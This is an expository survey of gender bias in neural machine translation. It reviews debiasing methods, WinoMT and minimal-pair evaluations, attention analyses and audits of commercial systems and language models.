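A more obvious way to balance the data is to add a gender-swapped copy of each sentence, in which "he" becomes "she" and "man" becomes "woman". This is easy in English, but in German a program has to work out which articles, nouns and pronouns refer to the person and change them all.

The German training data contained about 2.1 million sentence pairs with an English word such as "he" or "woman". Saunders and Byrne swapped the gendered words in these English sentences and used the baseline system to translate the results into German. Training on the original and swapped pairs together raised accuracy from 60.1% to 64.0% in German and from 49.6% to 52.8% in Spanish, but lowered it from 51.3% to 48.3% in Hebrew. Training on the 388 handwritten sentences had raised accuracy by 18 points in German and 14 in Hebrew.

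The weak results probably come from the German side of the swapped pairs. If the swapped English has a female doctor and the baseline translates her as *der Arzt*, training on that pair reinforces the mistake. One comparison supports this explanation. When the researchers trained on the original English sentences with the baseline's translations instead of the human ones, the model produced 3.9 masculine translations for every feminine one, compared with 3.1 after training on the human translations. The weak results therefore apply to gender swapping that relies on the baseline's translations, and accurately swapped pairs might work better.

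Training on ordinary translations can also strengthen the cue's effect, at least in general language models that haven't yet specialised in translation. Manna and colleagues found that this training raised such models' minimal pair accuracy. Before the training, most of the pairs that the models got right had occupations dominated by women. Afterwards, the correct pairs were more evenly distributed.

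### Choosing from the model's own translations

Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, tested whether the original system needed fine-tuning. A translation system normally considers several candidate translations and outputs the most probable. The researchers instead took the original system's translation, used the same model to rank versions of it with different genders, and kept the top 20. From these, they chose the version in which the most words for the person agreed in gender with the pronoun, using the model's probability to break ties.

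Ordinary search with 20 candidates was 59.0% accurate in German. The new procedure reached 84.2% when WinoMT supplied the person and gender, and 81.8% when a program had to work out whom the pronoun referred to. Fine-tuning and rescoring reached 79.6% in the same study. The new procedure did not change the model's weights. The model could already produce *die Ärztin*, but it assigned the masculine version a higher probability.

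These accuracies may overstate how well the method works. The method identifies the gender of translated words in nearly the same way as WinoMT's scoring program. If both mislabel a word, the method can pick a wrong translation that WinoMT counts as correct.

The method does have a practical advantage, since the label can come from outside the sentence. One news sentence in the study mentions "Calderon, who had led polls before election day", with no gendered pronoun, and the system translated "who" as the masculine *der*. Earlier sentences showed that Calderon was a woman, so the researchers could use that information to select a version with *die*.

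### Labels for speakers and words

A system can also learn to use gender labels during training. In *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019) added "FEMALE" or "MALE" to the beginning of every English sentence in a collection of European Parliament speeches. The label gives the speaker's gender, which determines the French translation of "I am happy" (*je suis heureux* for a man, *je suis heureuse* for a woman).

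The researchers compared ordinary systems with gender-labelled ones for ten language pairs. With labels, BLEU rose from 37.82 to 39.26 in French, and by much smaller but statistically significant amounts in Italian and Danish. It fell significantly in Finnish. The other six differences, including a drop of 0.19 points in Spanish, were not significant. The researchers had expected gains in the languages that mark the speaker's gender, but BLEU rose in Danish, which doesn't mark it, and did not rise in Spanish, which does.

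The French gain is too large to come from corrected genders alone. The earlier estimate implies that the labels would have had to correct about one word in every four sentences, but few sentences in the speeches are in the first person. BLEU also rose almost as much for male speakers (1.13 points) as for female speakers (1.22), although a system that defaults to masculine forms should already get the gender right for most men.

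Vanmassenhove and colleagues noticed that the labelled system often chose different words from the ordinary one, such as *plusieurs remarques* ("several remarks") instead of *un nombre de commentaires* ("a number of comments"). They suggest that the system had learned differences in how men and women speak. For example, the more assertive verb *croire* ("believe") ranked higher among men's words than women's in their data. If they are right, the label could introduce a new stereotype by making a woman sound less assertive in French than she did in English. But they trained only one system of each kind per language, so chance differences between training runs may also have contributed to the different word choices.

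A label for the whole sentence is also ambiguous when the sentence mentions several people. Stafanovičs, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations*, labelled individual words instead. A program found the grammatical gender of each word in the human translation and used it to label the corresponding English word as feminine, masculine, neuter or unknown. The labels covered words for objects as well as people, and because they came from grammar, nobody had to label people by hand.

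New text has no human translation to copy labels from, so the system also had to work without them. To train it for this, the researchers set randomly chosen labels to "unknown" and added a second copy of the training data with no gender information. For translating WinoMT, they took the labels either from the test set's answers or from AllenNLP and Hugging Face, two programs that identify whom each pronoun refers to. The table shows the accuracy in per cent.

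| Language | Baseline | Hugging Face labels | AllenNLP labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 66.7 | 77.6 | 81.5 | 89.0 |
| French | 48.6 | 67.8 | 74.4 | 81.5 |
| Latvian | 27.9 | 38.6 | 39.3 | 42.7 |
| Lithuanian | 38.0 | 43.4 | 47.2 | 52.8 |
| Russian | 32.3 | 45.4 | 51.4 | 55.9 |

Even when the occupation was labelled with the correct gender, the Russian system got little more than half of the genders right and still produced 2.5 masculine translations for every feminine one. A strong prior can outweigh a label, as it can other cues. Some of the remaining errors may also be cases where the analyser found no gender.

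In this study, using labels copied from the reference translation raised German BLEU from 45.4 to 49.5. This overstates the improvement because the labels give the system information about the reference's wording, even for words that don't refer to people. For example, the English word "injury" can be translated into Latvian as the feminine *trauma* or the masculine *ievainojums*, so the label reveals which one the reference uses. Setting every label to "unknown" gives a fairer measure of how well the system translates ordinary text. German BLEU was then 45.3, and the score differed significantly from the baseline only in Russian, where it was 0.4 points lower.

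### When one person's gender spreads to everyone

WinoMT sentences mention two people, but the test checks the translated gender of only the one the pronoun refers to. A system that gave both people the pronoun's gender would score 100%, even if it couldn't identify which of them the pronoun refers to. Minimal pair accuracy has the same weakness, because it also checks only one person.

Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, tested whether models also give the pronoun's gender to other people in the sentence. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", "she" is the developer. They measured how often the translation also gave the designer the gender of "she", and called the change from the baseline ΔL2. They tested the earlier fine-tuning method, with the sentences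 that contain none of WinoMT's occupations, and four versions with tags, such as "the trainer \<F\> finished the work". The baseline's accuracy was 60.1% in German and 49.6% in Spanish.

| Training sentences | German accuracy (%) | German ΔL2 | Spanish accuracy (%) | Spanish ΔL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person with "his" or "her", no tags | 82.3 | 27.4 | 66.3 | 29.7 |
| One tagged person with "his" or "her" | 81.7 | 26.6 | 69.0 | 26.4 |
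| One tagged person, no pronoun | 84.1 | 24.2 | 70.9 | 13.2 |
| Two people with different tags | 77.4 | 1.1 | 80.6 | 0.3 |
| A bare list of two tagged people | 80.6 | 2.0 | 83.1 | 8.7 |

The first three systems applied the pronoun's gender to the other person far more often than the baseline did. The first two applied it to the other person even more often than to the person the pronoun referred to. Saunders and colleagues suggest that these systems may simply apply the gender to the first person mentioned, who is the wrong person in about two thirds of WinoMT's sentences.

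This changes how to interpret the earlier success with 388 sentences. Each of those sentences mentions only one person, so the model could learn to use "her" without learning whom it refers to. Making the designer a woman isn't a mistranslation in itself, since the English doesn't indicate the designer's gender, but the system would make real errors in a sentence about a woman and a man.

Training on two people with different tags almost eliminated the spread. This version was also more accurate in Spanish than any of the single-person versions, though its accuracy in German was a few points lower. All five systems used rescoring, and their BLEU scores stayed within 0.3 points of the baseline, so nobody could have discovered the spread from BLEU.

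The system trained on sentences with two tagged people had also learned nothing useful about pronouns. Without tags in the test sentences, its accuracy was 57.5% in German and 47.9% in Spanish, slightly below the baseline in both languages. A tag therefore helps only if the person the pronoun refers to has already been identified.

### Gender cues in prompts

With a general language model, a user can put the gender label in the prompt without training the model. Tran, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Explicit Gender Information Improve Zero-Shot Machine Translation?* They used five Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 72 billion parameters to translate English into German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. They either added a tag, as in "carpenter (female)", or gave an instruction such as "Use the feminine form for 'carpenter'".

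The researchers measured quality with a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. The tag raised scores in 18 of 20 comparisons, and the instruction raised them in 14 of 20. The largest gain was 1.3 points, for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model in Portuguese, and most gains were well under one point. When the researchers deliberately gave the wrong gender, scores fell below those of the ordinary prompt in every comparison, which shows that the labels affected the translations even when they were false.

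Tran and colleagues don't report how many translations had the correct gender, so their results aren't comparable with WinoMT accuracies. They asked another language model to compare the translations in pairs, and the tagged version won more often than it lost, by 20 to 42 percentage points. However, they told the judging model in the prompt which gender to look for and asked it to check that the translation followed the gender instruction, so the comparison partly measured whether the translation model followed the label.

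Tran and colleagues also didn't check whether the tag changed the gender of other people in the sentence. In their Italian example, the English source says a mechanic solved a problem for an editor "and she charged a thousand dollars". The ordinary prompt produced a male mechanic and a female editor. With the tag, the mechanic became *la meccanica*, as intended, and the editor stayed *la redattrice*. They treat the feminine editor as correct, although the English never gives the editor's gender. A single example can't show whether the tag affects the second person, but the test should include that person's gender.

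### Where the label comes from

All of these experiments need a source of labels, and a program that infers them can bring the stereotype back. In the German system of Stafanovičs and colleagues, ΔS, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical cases, was 14.4 without labels, 1.7 with correct labels and 11.1 with AllenNLP's labels. AllenNLP's labels improved accuracy by 15 points but left most of the gap. The program probably connects "she" with the nurse more readily than with the doctor, as the coreference systems tested on WinoBias did.

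Not every program has this problem. Saunders and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model trained on pronoun puzzles, to choose the person for the tag. It agreed with WinoMT's answer in 84% of sentences and did equally well on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical ones. With RoBERTa's tags, the German system trained on sentences about two people reached 79.9%, surprisingly higher than the 77.4% it reached with the correct tags.

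Tran and colleagues report a much higher figure for Llama 3.3 70B, which inferred the right gender 99.34% of the time. But their prompt named the person the pronoun referred to, so the model only had to give that person's gender. It could do this by looking for "he" or "she" in the sentence, which is much easier than RoBERTa's task of choosing between two people.

The prompt also allowed only two answers, male and female, which was reasonable for a test where every sentence had a gender cue. Given a sentence without one, such as "The doctor had been busy", the model would have to guess, presumably from the same stereotypes as before, and the translation prompt would then present the guess as a fact. A labelling system for ordinary text needs a third option, such as the "ambiguous" label that human annotators use in *ConGA* for people whose gender the sentence doesn't indicate. The annotators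 also give each person in the sentence a separate identifier, so that one person's label can't be mistaken for another's.

Sometimes the gender cue is in an earlier sentence. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) tested this in eight languages, counting a translation as correct only if it had at least one word of the correct gender and none of the wrong one. Accuracy was 47.0% when the model saw only the sentence to be translated and 67.5% when it saw the whole paragraph. An explicit instruction about gender raised accuracy to 72.9%. When the model had to write this instruction itself, accuracy was 60.7%, lower than with the paragraph alone. Inferring a gender label first can therefore lose information that the model would otherwise have used.

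In speech translation, the speaker's voice can also indicate gender. Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026) describes HGAST, a correction layer that Chandresh Kumar Maurya's team at the Indian Institute of Technology Indore built for translations into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. In Hindi, a man says *gaya* for "went" and a woman says *gayi*. HGAST estimates the speaker's gender from the voice, substitutes the matching verb form, and checks that the meaning and grammar haven't changed. Like rescoring, it changes only the gendered words in the existing translation, so the translation model needs no retraining.

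According to Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026), accuracy for female speakers reached 98.88% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi. Results for women alone don't measure how well the tool distinguishes women from men, because a tool that always used feminine verbs would also score 100%.

A voice is also a less reliable cue than a pronoun. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* warns that relying on it can be unsuitable or harmful for some users, and *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues) raises the same risk of misgendering speakers. Transgender people and children are the usual examples. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) therefore presents a system that can infer gender from the audio or let the user set it to masculine or feminine. On MuST-SHE, a speech test set, the system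 translated an average of more than 90% of gendered words correctly in Spanish and Italian.

When written text gives no cue to a person's gender, the system can offer the user several translations. "The secretary was angry with the boss" mentions two people of unknown gender, so there are four possible combinations of genders. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) describes a model that produces one translation containing both forms of each gendered phrase and links each phrase to the person whose gender determines its form. Choosing a gender for the secretary then changes only the phrases linked to the secretary.

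## Tests of whether existing systems follow gender cues

Debiasing can correct a translation only if the system would otherwise have ignored the gender cue, so how much it can help depends on how often existing systems ignore these cues. Early tests found that they did so very often. Later results are more mixed, partly because the models differ and partly because the tests count correct translations differently.

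### Four commercial systems in 2019

The original WinoMT study was the first large audit. Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems on sentences in which a pronoun shows the gender of a person named by occupation. The table shows the percentage of sentences in which each system gave that person the right gender. Amazon did not offer Ukrainian.

| Language | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | SYSTRAN |
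|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 53.1 | 47.3 | 59.4 | 45.6 |
| French | 63.6 | 44.7 | 55.2 | 45.0 |
| Italian | 39.6 | 39.8 | 42.4 | 38.9 |
| Russian | 37.7 | 36.8 | 39.7 | 37.3 |
| Ukrainian | 38.4 | 41.3 | – | 28.9 |
| Hebrew | 53.7 | 48.1 | 50.5 | 46.6 |
| Arabic | 48.5 | 47.3 | 49.8 | 47.0 |
| German | 59.4 | 74.1 | 62.4 | 48.6 |

Only 9 of the 31 accuracy figures are above 50%. Random guessing, to which Stanovsky and colleagues compare this performance, would probably score slightly below 50%, because 240 of the 3,888 sentences are neutral. In later studies, the overall accuracies match the separate figures for men and women only if the scoring program counts every neutral sentence as an error. With that scoring, a perfect system gets 93.8% and a system that ignores all pronouns gets about 47%.

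The two most accurate systems showed strong stereotyping. Microsoft's German system performed equally well for men and women (a ΔG of 0.0), but much better on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones (a ΔS of 30.2). Google's French system had a ΔG of 6.4 and a ΔS of 26.7. SYSTRAN's French system showed less stereotyping (a ΔS of 9.4) but did much better for men than for women (a ΔG of 44.0), which suggests that it translated most people as masculine whatever their occupation.

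The Russian figures may understate how well systems follow gender cues. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* points out that many Russian speakers find *врачиха*, the feminine word for "doctor", rude. They use the masculine *врач* for a female doctor and sometimes show her gender in the verb. WinoMT checks only the occupation word, so it would count this ordinary Russian as an error.

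A system that translated well in general did not necessarily get gender right. Stanovsky and colleagues also tested the system that won the English–German track of the 2018 WMT competition, and it got 52.5% of the genders right, far below Microsoft's 74.1%.

In another experiment, the researchers added "pretty" before every woman's occupation and "handsome" before every man's. Google's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian. For example, "the baker" became *el panadero* despite the pronoun "she", but "the pretty baker" became *la panadera bonita*. The system could therefore produce the feminine word, but the pronoun alone did not make it do so. Adding these adjectives is not a remedy, because someone has to know the person's gender to choose the right one, and it replaces one stereotype with another.

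### "My sister is a carpenter"

When a system gets a gender wrong on WinoMT, it may have connected "she" with the wrong person, or it may have connected "she" with the right person and still followed the stereotype. Renduchintala and Williams (2022), in *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender*, ruled out the first explanation by writing sentences about only one person, such as "My sister is a carpenter" and "That nurse is a funny man". They used a small grammar to combine cues, occupations and adjectives into as many as 1.8 million English sentences, then tested freely available models in 20 target languages.

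They sorted the translations into correct, wrong and inconclusive, where inconclusive meant that the software could not determine the gender. WinoMT's standard procedure counts inconclusive cases as errors. In Italian, the larger version of the multilingual model M2M-100 got 53% right, 25% wrong and 22% inconclusive, so the standard procedure would have given it an error rate of 47%. The same model did best in Portuguese (74% correct) and German (73%), and worst in Urdu (44%).

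These results are poor for such easy sentences, and they suggest that finding the right person was not the main difficulty on WinoMT. The multilingual model mBART got 47% of these sentences right in Italian, or 59% excluding the inconclusive ones, and later scored 60.9% on the Italian WinoMT. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different software to detect gender and many of Renduchintala and Williams's sentences contain stereotyped adjectives. But if the second person in a WinoMT sentence caused most of the errors, mBART should have scored much higher on sentences with only one person.

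Models made more errors when the gender cue didn't match the occupation's stereotype. In German, the larger M2M-100 was 13 points less accurate when a masculine cue came with an occupation stereotyped as female (a brother who is a nurse) than when it came with one stereotyped as male. With feminine cues, a mismatch lowered accuracy by 31 points. Renduchintala and Williams see this as androcentrism, the treatment of men as the norm. We would expect the same pattern from the two-number model of a prior and a cue if the prior leans masculine overall. The prior would then lean only weakly feminine for "nurse", so a masculine cue could easily overcome it, but strongly masculine for "carpenter", so a feminine cue would have more difficulty.

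To test for a masculine default without the influence of stereotypes, the researchers invented occupations like "plumbervist" and "farper". The model still did better with masculine cues. But the invented words were not entirely free of stereotypes, since they blend parts of real occupation names. "Nurson" ranked first among them after feminine cues and last after masculine ones, so the model probably recognised the beginning of "nurse".

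The baseline in the 2019 experiment with debiased vectors may have done so well with "her" because the decoder had already written the feminine *La* before it reached "friend". If so, systems should do better when the cue comes before the occupation. Renduchintala and Williams expected this too, but found no noticeable difference between sentences like "That engineer is my sister" and "He works as an engineer". Accuracy was slightly higher when there were cues on both sides of the occupation, perhaps simply because there were more cues.

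The scoring checks the gender of the occupation word but not its meaning. The paper's example of a correct translation is "Mi hermana es carpenteria". The Spanish for a female carpenter is *carpintera*, and the model's word looks like a misspelling of *carpintería*, "carpentry", which is feminine regardless of the carpenter's gender. Mistakes like this can make a model look better at translating sentences about women than it is.

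Renduchintala and Williams also argue that earlier tests, including WinoMT, used ambiguous sentences with no correct gender. This overstates the ambiguity of WinoMT, since people agree on whom the pronoun refers to in roughly 95% of cases on the two test sets it comes from. But readers need some common sense to work this out, and they need none to see that the carpenter in "My sister is a carpenter" is a woman. WinoMT is therefore the harder test, and getting the carpenter's gender wrong in the simpler sentence is a clearer mistake.

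### When a stereotype gives the right answer

Both tests can give credit to a system that does not use the cue. For example, a system that always writes the feminine word for "nurse" gets the gender of every female nurse right. Minimal pair accuracy avoids this by giving credit only when the system uses the right gender with both "he" and "she".

The table compares minimal pair accuracy with plain accuracy for English–Italian. In 2025, Manna and colleagues tested the first three models, which have an encoder and a decoder. In March 2026, they added three decoder-only models with 7 billion parameters each. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on text in several languages, including translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained further to follow translation instructions.

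| Model | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy for women (%) | Minimal pair accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6 | 20.6 | 6.1 |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0 | 41.8 | 30.2 |
| mBART | 60.9 | 46.5 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 | 48.9 | 23.3 | 13.1 |
| TowerBase | 47.4 | 22.6 | 12.3 |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6 | 52.0 | 36.7 |

Llama 2 had an accuracy of 48.9%, but it adjusted the gender to match the pronoun in only about one minimal pair in eight.

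The published figures also give an estimate of how many correct translations did not depend on the pronoun. In the paired sentences, Llama 2 translated 24.7% of the women correctly, but it translated both the woman and the man correctly in only 13.1% of the pairs. So in almost half of the cases where it correctly used the feminine for the woman, it failed to use the masculine for the man in the otherwise identical sentence. A few of these failures may be words whose gender the software couldn't detect. The corresponding share is about 72% for OPUS-MT, 31% for TowerInstruct and 21% for mBART.

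mBART, an encoder–decoder model, had the highest minimal pair accuracy of the six, even though the newer decoder-only models are much larger. Its lead over TowerInstruct is too small to mean much, because TowerInstruct's score fell from 36.7% to 33.3% when the researchers reran it with a slightly different setup for a later paper.

Of the pairs that OPUS-MT got right, 82% involved occupations held mostly by women, such as librarian. The share was 62% for mBART and 50% for TowerInstruct. None of the three encoder–decoder models produced *la meccanica* for a female mechanic.

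A masculine prior alone can explain why models get the librarian pairs right and the mechanic pairs wrong, so the pairs don't establish Manna and colleagues' conclusion that the encoder–decoder models take masculine cues into account more consistently than feminine ones. Suppose that "she" adds 1.5 to the log-odds of the feminine form and "he" subtracts 1.5, so that the two cues are equally strong. If "librarian" has a prior of −0.5, the log-odds are 1.0 with "she" and −2.0 with "he", and the model gets both right. If "mechanic" has a prior of −3.0, the log-odds are −1.5 with "she" and −4.5 with "he", and the model uses the masculine form for both.

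### What models write after "they"

Manna and colleagues measured the prior directly by replacing the pronouns in WinoMT with "they" or "them", as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair". They left out translations in which the software found no gender.

Llama 2 used the masculine in 85.3% of the remaining translations, TowerBase in 85.6% and TowerInstruct in 75.2%. TowerInstruct also had by far the highest minimal pair accuracy of the three. Manna and colleagues concluded from this that instruction training makes models use context more and favor the masculine less. That would fit the idea that more neutral models follow cues better.

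Their results from November 2026 no longer support the second half of that conclusion. Manna and colleagues tested two translation models, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus, both built on the general language model Gemma 2. All three have 9 billion parameters. In the table, "pairs" is minimal pair accuracy and "masculine" is the share of masculine forms after "they", both in per cent.

| Language | Gemma 2: pairs | Gemma 2: masculine | GemmaX2: pairs | GemmaX2: masculine | TowerPlus: pairs | TowerPlus: masculine |
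|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 10.2 | 85.7 | 43.2 | 78.1 | 64.3 | 89.1 |
| Spanish | 20.4 | 87.4 | 72.2 | 73.4 | 87.0 | 92.8 |
| French | 10.4 | 83.7 | 55.8 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 90.6 |
| German | 23.9 | 86.1 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 79.9 | 89.4 |

Training for translation made GemmaX2 less masculine by default and TowerPlus more so. Both became much better at following the pronoun, and TowerPlus, which had the stronger masculine default, did better in all four languages. A weaker default might improve TowerPlus further, but its results show that giving the cue more weight can matter more than having a neutral default.

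The test with "they" has two limitations. First, "they" can be plural. In the sentence about the developer and the hairdresser, it could refer to both of them or to someone else. Second, counting only the model's chosen translation can exaggerate its gender preference. A model that assigns the masculine form a probability of 55% for every occupation would choose it every time and score 100%, the same as a model that assigns the feminine form no probability.

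*Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* avoids the second problem by drawing 128 random translations of each sentence and measuring how much they vary. The gender should be nearly constant when the sentence has "she" and evenly mixed when it has "they". The three systems in the study, OPUS-MT, a debiased OPUS-MT and M2M-100, often did not meet this standard. In one Spanish example with "protester", the existing models gave *la* too little probability after "she" and *el* too much after "they". Systems with high accuracy on clear sentences were not necessarily uncertain about ambiguous ones.

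The study also tested the hard-debiasing of OPUS-MT on sentences with both "he" and "she", whereas the original experiment used only anti-stereotypical sentences. Debiasing raised gender accuracy from 67.95% to 68.13% in Spanish, from 64.27% to 64.79% in French and from 45.34% to 46.12% in Ukrainian, but lowered it from 48.57% to 48.42% in Russian. COMET scores hardly changed.

These effects are much smaller than the earlier gain of 3.4 percentage points in Hebrew, so part of that gain may have come from changes that made translations of stereotypical sentences worse. However, Russian is the only language in both studies, and it gained very little in the first.

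### Attention to the pronoun

Manna and colleagues also examined the models' attention weights for signs that the models use the pronoun. Each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the words it draws on. A large weight on "she" when the head updates "librarian" may mean that the pronoun's gender affects how the model represents the occupation.

For the three encoder–decoder models, Manna and colleagues measured this weight in the encoder, averaged over the pairs that each model translated correctly. The sentences have about 13 words, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give the pronoun a weight of about 0.08. In OPUS-MT, only one head, in the second of six layers, was clearly above this level. NLLB-200 and mBART each had at least two such heads, in deeper layers. In OPUS-MT and mBART, "she" received more concentrated attention than "he".

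In the decoder-only models, the researchers measured attention to "she" as the model wrote the Italian article and occupation. The weights were largest in the middle layers. One head in layer 15 gave "she" a weight of 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. When the models wrote the word for the other person in the sentence, the two most prominent heads gave "she" a weight of at most 0.04. This control suggests that the heads don't simply react to every pronoun.

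Even so, these measurements show only a correlation. A high weight means that a head reads from the pronoun's vector, but not necessarily that it passes on gender information or that later layers use that information. Among the three related models, most of the increase in attention came between Llama 2 and TowerBase, but minimal pair accuracy fell from 13.1% to 12.3%. Between TowerBase and TowerInstruct, the same head's weight rose by only 0.02, while minimal pair accuracy tripled.

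The researchers also analysed only correct pairs, so they can't say whether the heads pay less attention to the pronoun when the translation is wrong. Since the encoder–decoder models mostly got pairs with female-dominated occupations right, "she" was usually the expected pronoun in these sentences and "he" the unexpected one. The difference in attention between "she" and "he" could therefore reflect how expected each pronoun was, as well as its gender.

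Manna and colleagues obtained causal evidence by switching such heads off, which made many feminine translations masculine. Anti-stereotypical translations generally changed more often than stereotypical ones. This makes sense if the heads carry the cue, because a system needs the cue to translate a female mechanic as feminine in Italian but may not need it for a female nurse.

### Sentences from real talks

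Template sentences like WinoMT's may make systems look worse than they are on ordinary text. *ConGA* instead used English sentences from recorded talks, and a linguist marked the gender of each person mentioned in the English and in Italian translations by TowerInstruct and mBART. The English had 294 feminine mentions, 356 masculine ones and 909 whose gender the sentence didn't make clear.

The paper reports that TowerInstruct reproduced only 35.4% of the feminine mentions. This is a misleading measure of errors because it counts every mention whose gender isn't visible in the Italian as a failure. Italian usually drops "she" and "we", and adjectives such as *sensibile* have one form for both genders. Among the feminine mentions that the study could match to a gendered Italian word, TowerInstruct translated 104 as feminine and 8 as masculine, so 93% were correct. mBART translated 88 as feminine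 and 25 as masculine, so 78% were correct. Masculine mentions were almost never given the wrong gender.

TowerInstruct's 93% is far above its 52% for women on WinoMT, probably in part because half of WinoMT's sentences contradict a stereotype and all of them depend on an occupation word. In the talks, the gendered word is often an adjective or participle. For example, when a speaker says that "women have been trained to think that we are overreacting", the Italian adjective *reattive* has to be feminine, and the sentence involves no stereotype about an occupation.

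When the English didn't make the gender clear, both models usually produced masculine forms. TowerInstruct did so in 215 of 250 cases (86%), compared with 75.2% in the test with "they", and mBART did so in 221 of 250 (88%).

The human annotation also caught errors that WinoMT would miss. In a sentence about women who had to leave work when they married, both models wrote the feminine *sposate* for "married" and then referred to the same women with the masculine pronoun *li*. TowerInstruct used both genders for one person when it translated "you're still dry, you're just being nice" with the feminine *asciutta* for "dry" and the masculine *il bravo* for "nice".

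### GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude

Tests of larger models mostly use source languages without gendered pronouns. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) uses 3,950 sentences in languages such as Indonesian, Finnish and Turkish to test translation into English. In 1,567 of them, the context determines the pronoun. For example, if Isabella likes sports, Ali likes music and one of them wants to be a professional athlete, the translation should use "she". For the remaining sentences, the researchers accepted only "one" as a correct pronoun, which considerably lowers the overall scores and makes them a poor measure of whether models follow gender cues.

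On the sentences with a definite answer, GPT-4 chose the right pronoun 89.3% of the time, Google Translate 55.5% and mBART 40.2%. Always writing "he" would be right about 52% of the time, hardly worse than Google Translate, which wrote "he" in 85% of these sentences. GPT-4 wrote "he" in 54% and "she" in 44%, close to the correct proportions. NLLB-200 left out part of the sentence in about 30% of cases.

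GPT-4's result is encouraging, but the test may have favoured it because GPT-4 wrote the first drafts of most of the English sentences. The test also measures general reasoning as much as the handling of gender. In one example, the uncle is an astronaut, the aunt is a chef, and one of them often prepares food in zero gravity. GPT-4 and Google Translate both wrongly chose "she". This could reflect a stereotype about women and cooking, but a model that only connected "food" with "chef" would make the same error, and would wrongly choose "he" if the uncle were the chef and the aunt the astronaut.

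Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) tested more recent commercial models in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*. They translated WinoMT into Basque, which has no gendered pronouns, so the gender cues disappeared. They then had 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google Translate, translate the 1,827 Basque sentences into Spanish, and most systems also translated them into French. Like the test with "they", this measures only what a system does without a cue.

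Every system preferred masculine forms. In the Basque Country, 96.5% of housekeepers are women, but the systems' average masculine score for housekeepers in Spanish implies that they used masculine forms for roughly 85% of them. Nurse was the only occupation for which several systems consistently used mostly feminine forms.

Murillo and colleagues also compared the gender shares for each occupation with local employment statistics. The correlation in Spanish was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.39 for Google Translate and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. A higher correlation means a system's choices vary more closely with the real share of women in each occupation. A system with a higher correlation isn't necessarily less biased overall, since it could make every occupation far too masculine and still rank them correctly. The correlation also doesn't show whether GPT-5 would use the feminine form for a carpenter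 if the sentence called her "she".

No published study appears to measure how well the strongest models of late 2026 follow gender cues in translation. The minimal pair tests covered only models with at most 9 billion parameters. *Translate With Care* tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and the Basque test of GPT-5 and Claude contains no gender cues.

Larger models may well do better. The larger M2M-100 got 73% of the unambiguous German sentences right, compared with 54% for the smaller one, and GPT-4 did far better than the smaller systems on sentences that require reasoning. But the difference between Gemma 2 and TowerPlus shows that size isn't the only factor. Nobody can therefore calculate a current model's accuracy from these results.

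All three papers by Manna and colleagues open with ChatGPT mistranslating the same sentence, in which a cook made soup for the housekeeper "because he helped clean the room". ChatGPT translated this male housekeeper as the feminine *la governante* in March 2025, September 2025 and July 2026. The researchers chose the sentence as an illustration, so it does not show how often such errors occur. The sentence is also unusually hard to translate, because the masculine *il governante* normally means a ruler and a translator would have to find a different word. Running all 1,582 minimal pairs through a current model would measure how often it makes these errors, and requires access only to the model's translations.

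## What BLEU, learned metrics and human editors register when gender is wrong

In the 2019 experiment, a system that nearly always ignored the gender cue "her" scored higher on BLEU than the baseline, which nearly always followed it. A 2021 study of faster translation systems gives better evidence on whether BLEU reflects gender, because it covers many systems and several training runs of each.

### Faster systems and female mechanics

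Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, tested four common ways of making a system faster:

- Greedy search picks the most probable next word at every step instead of comparing five candidate translations.
- Average attention gives all the words that the decoder has already written the same weight, which saves calculating a separate weight for each.
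- A shallow decoder has fewer layers, such as two instead of six.
- Quantisation stores the model's weights as 8-bit numbers.

They combined these into 56 versions each for Spanish and German and averaged the results over three training runs. To measure gender accuracy, they wrote SimpleGEN, short template sentences such as "That physician is a funny lady!" and "My sister is a mechanic", and used a dictionary of masculine and feminine occupation words to check whether each translation was correct. They measured BLEU on standard general test sets.

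The table compares the ordinary systems with versions that use all four speed-ups. The last four columns show the percentage of people whose occupation had the right gender.

| System | Time (s) | BLEU | Men, "male" jobs | Men, "female" jobs | Women, "female" jobs | Women, "male" jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, ordinary | 3,663 | 33.2 | 88.2 | 48.1 | 69.4 | 41.7 |
| Spanish, fast | 680 | 31.1 | 82.3 | 43.4 | 58.7 | 29.5 |
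| German, ordinary | 3,653 | 27.2 | 74.2 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 31.6 |
| German, fast | 733 | 24.7 | 70.3 | 36.7 | 46.3 | 14.8 |

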